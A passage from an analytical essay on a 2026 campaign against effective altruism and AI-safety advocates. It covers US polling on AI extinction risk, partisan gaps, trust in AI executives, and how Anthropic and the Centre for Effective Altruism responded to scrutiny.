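Critics who think the movement serves billionaires or AI companies, such as Gyauch-Lewis and Williams, don't fit either explanation well. They aren't defending the industry, and their complaints don't depend on anyone having hidden a fear of extinction. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". The donor had a financial interest but also objected to the beliefs themselves.

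MIRI and PauseAI also seem to have escaped the worst of this campaign. Coxon and the letter's signatories are more useful cases because they were both open and influential, and opponents attacked them anyway.

### What the public believed

Before the September campaign, many Americans already thought AI might end humanity, but few considered it an important political issue. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

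The best-known poll from September was conducted online by Public First for Politico, with 2,064 adults. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Newspapers reported the total, 63%. In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. The 63% can't be compared directly with Jain's 27%, because someone can see a moderate risk of something without thinking it likely.

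Forlini cited the poll as a sign that anti-AI feeling had grown since the administration began its attacks. But Public First interviewed people from 13 to 15 September, starting the day before Trump called the danger a hoax. The poll is good evidence of what people thought as the campaign began, but it provides very little evidence of the campaign's effect.

Later polls are more useful for that. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival, and that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down.

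In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of Americans thought so. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. At the end of the month, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The pollsters asked different questions, so we can't infer a trend. But after six weeks of hearing that the danger was a hoax, most Americans evidently still took it seriously.

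The answers differed by party. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares September 2026 with 2023, when 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gives figures from the week after Trump's remarks.

| September 2026 | Left-leaning group | Right-leaning group |
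|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) |
| Development should pause | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) |
| AI risks are "very serious" | 53% (Democrats) | 29% (Republicans) |

The gap between liberals and conservatives is partly what we would expect if people believed the accusers out of party loyalty. But it opened because liberals became more worried about AI, while conservatives were about as worried in 2026 as in 2023. Perhaps Sacks and his allies kept conservatives from becoming more concerned as AI improved, or perhaps Trump's hostility made liberals more receptive. We can't tell from only two dates. Even so, although Trump called the risk a hoax, most of his voters in the Politico poll saw a risk.

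In the Politico poll, about half of the respondents also thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. This is a fairly good result for candor, since these leaders had spoken openly but stood to profit from AI. However, Quinnipiac University found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people must therefore think that these executives mean what they say and still not trust them.

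Quinnipiac University's results also offer some support for moderated framing. When asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. An adviser who talks about pathogens and hackers is therefore addressing the more common worry.

The questions were about AI, so none of these results shows whether the campaign reduced trust in effective altruism. Someone could have become more afraid of AI in September and also decided that effective altruists were a cult. Futrelle thinks the vast majority of Americans have never heard of the movement. The advisers most needed the trust of a few hundred officials and their staff, and no pollster seems to have asked them.

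### Anthropic's distance and the movement's openness

Anthropic's leaders had been trying to avoid being associated with effective altruism before the memo appeared. In 2025, Daniela Amodei told Wired that she didn't "identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has insisted that he isn't a member of the movement.

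These denials may be true. A person can marry a member of a movement, hire from it and take its donors' money without identifying with it. But Time had found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders, so the denials alone left out something relevant. They also gave the company little protection, since the memo named Amodei anyway. Anthropic might have done better to list the ties itself and explain where its leaders disagree with the movement. That would probably not have changed the memo, but it would have left less for a reporter to discover.

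The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement without directing it, has chosen to explain itself more. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that the scrutiny was a chance to open up because "people are curious to learn about us now". In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he said the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them". He added that AI safety gets the most emphasis but global health and development has received much more money for years.

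That last point counters the claim that effective altruism is only a cover for fear of AI. It may also remind critics of Weiss-Blatt's complaint that the movement talks to the public about poverty and to its own members about AI. Robinson reduced this risk by mentioning AI first.

Effective altruism has no official spokesperson. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks this is a good thing, but admitted that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". In 2026, many people first heard of the movement from Sacks and the Pentagon. Robinson said it was "on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at its New York conference in October. Most people who attend such a conference already like effective altruism, so a better measure would be whether congressional offices that once hosted Horizon fellows still want them in 2027.
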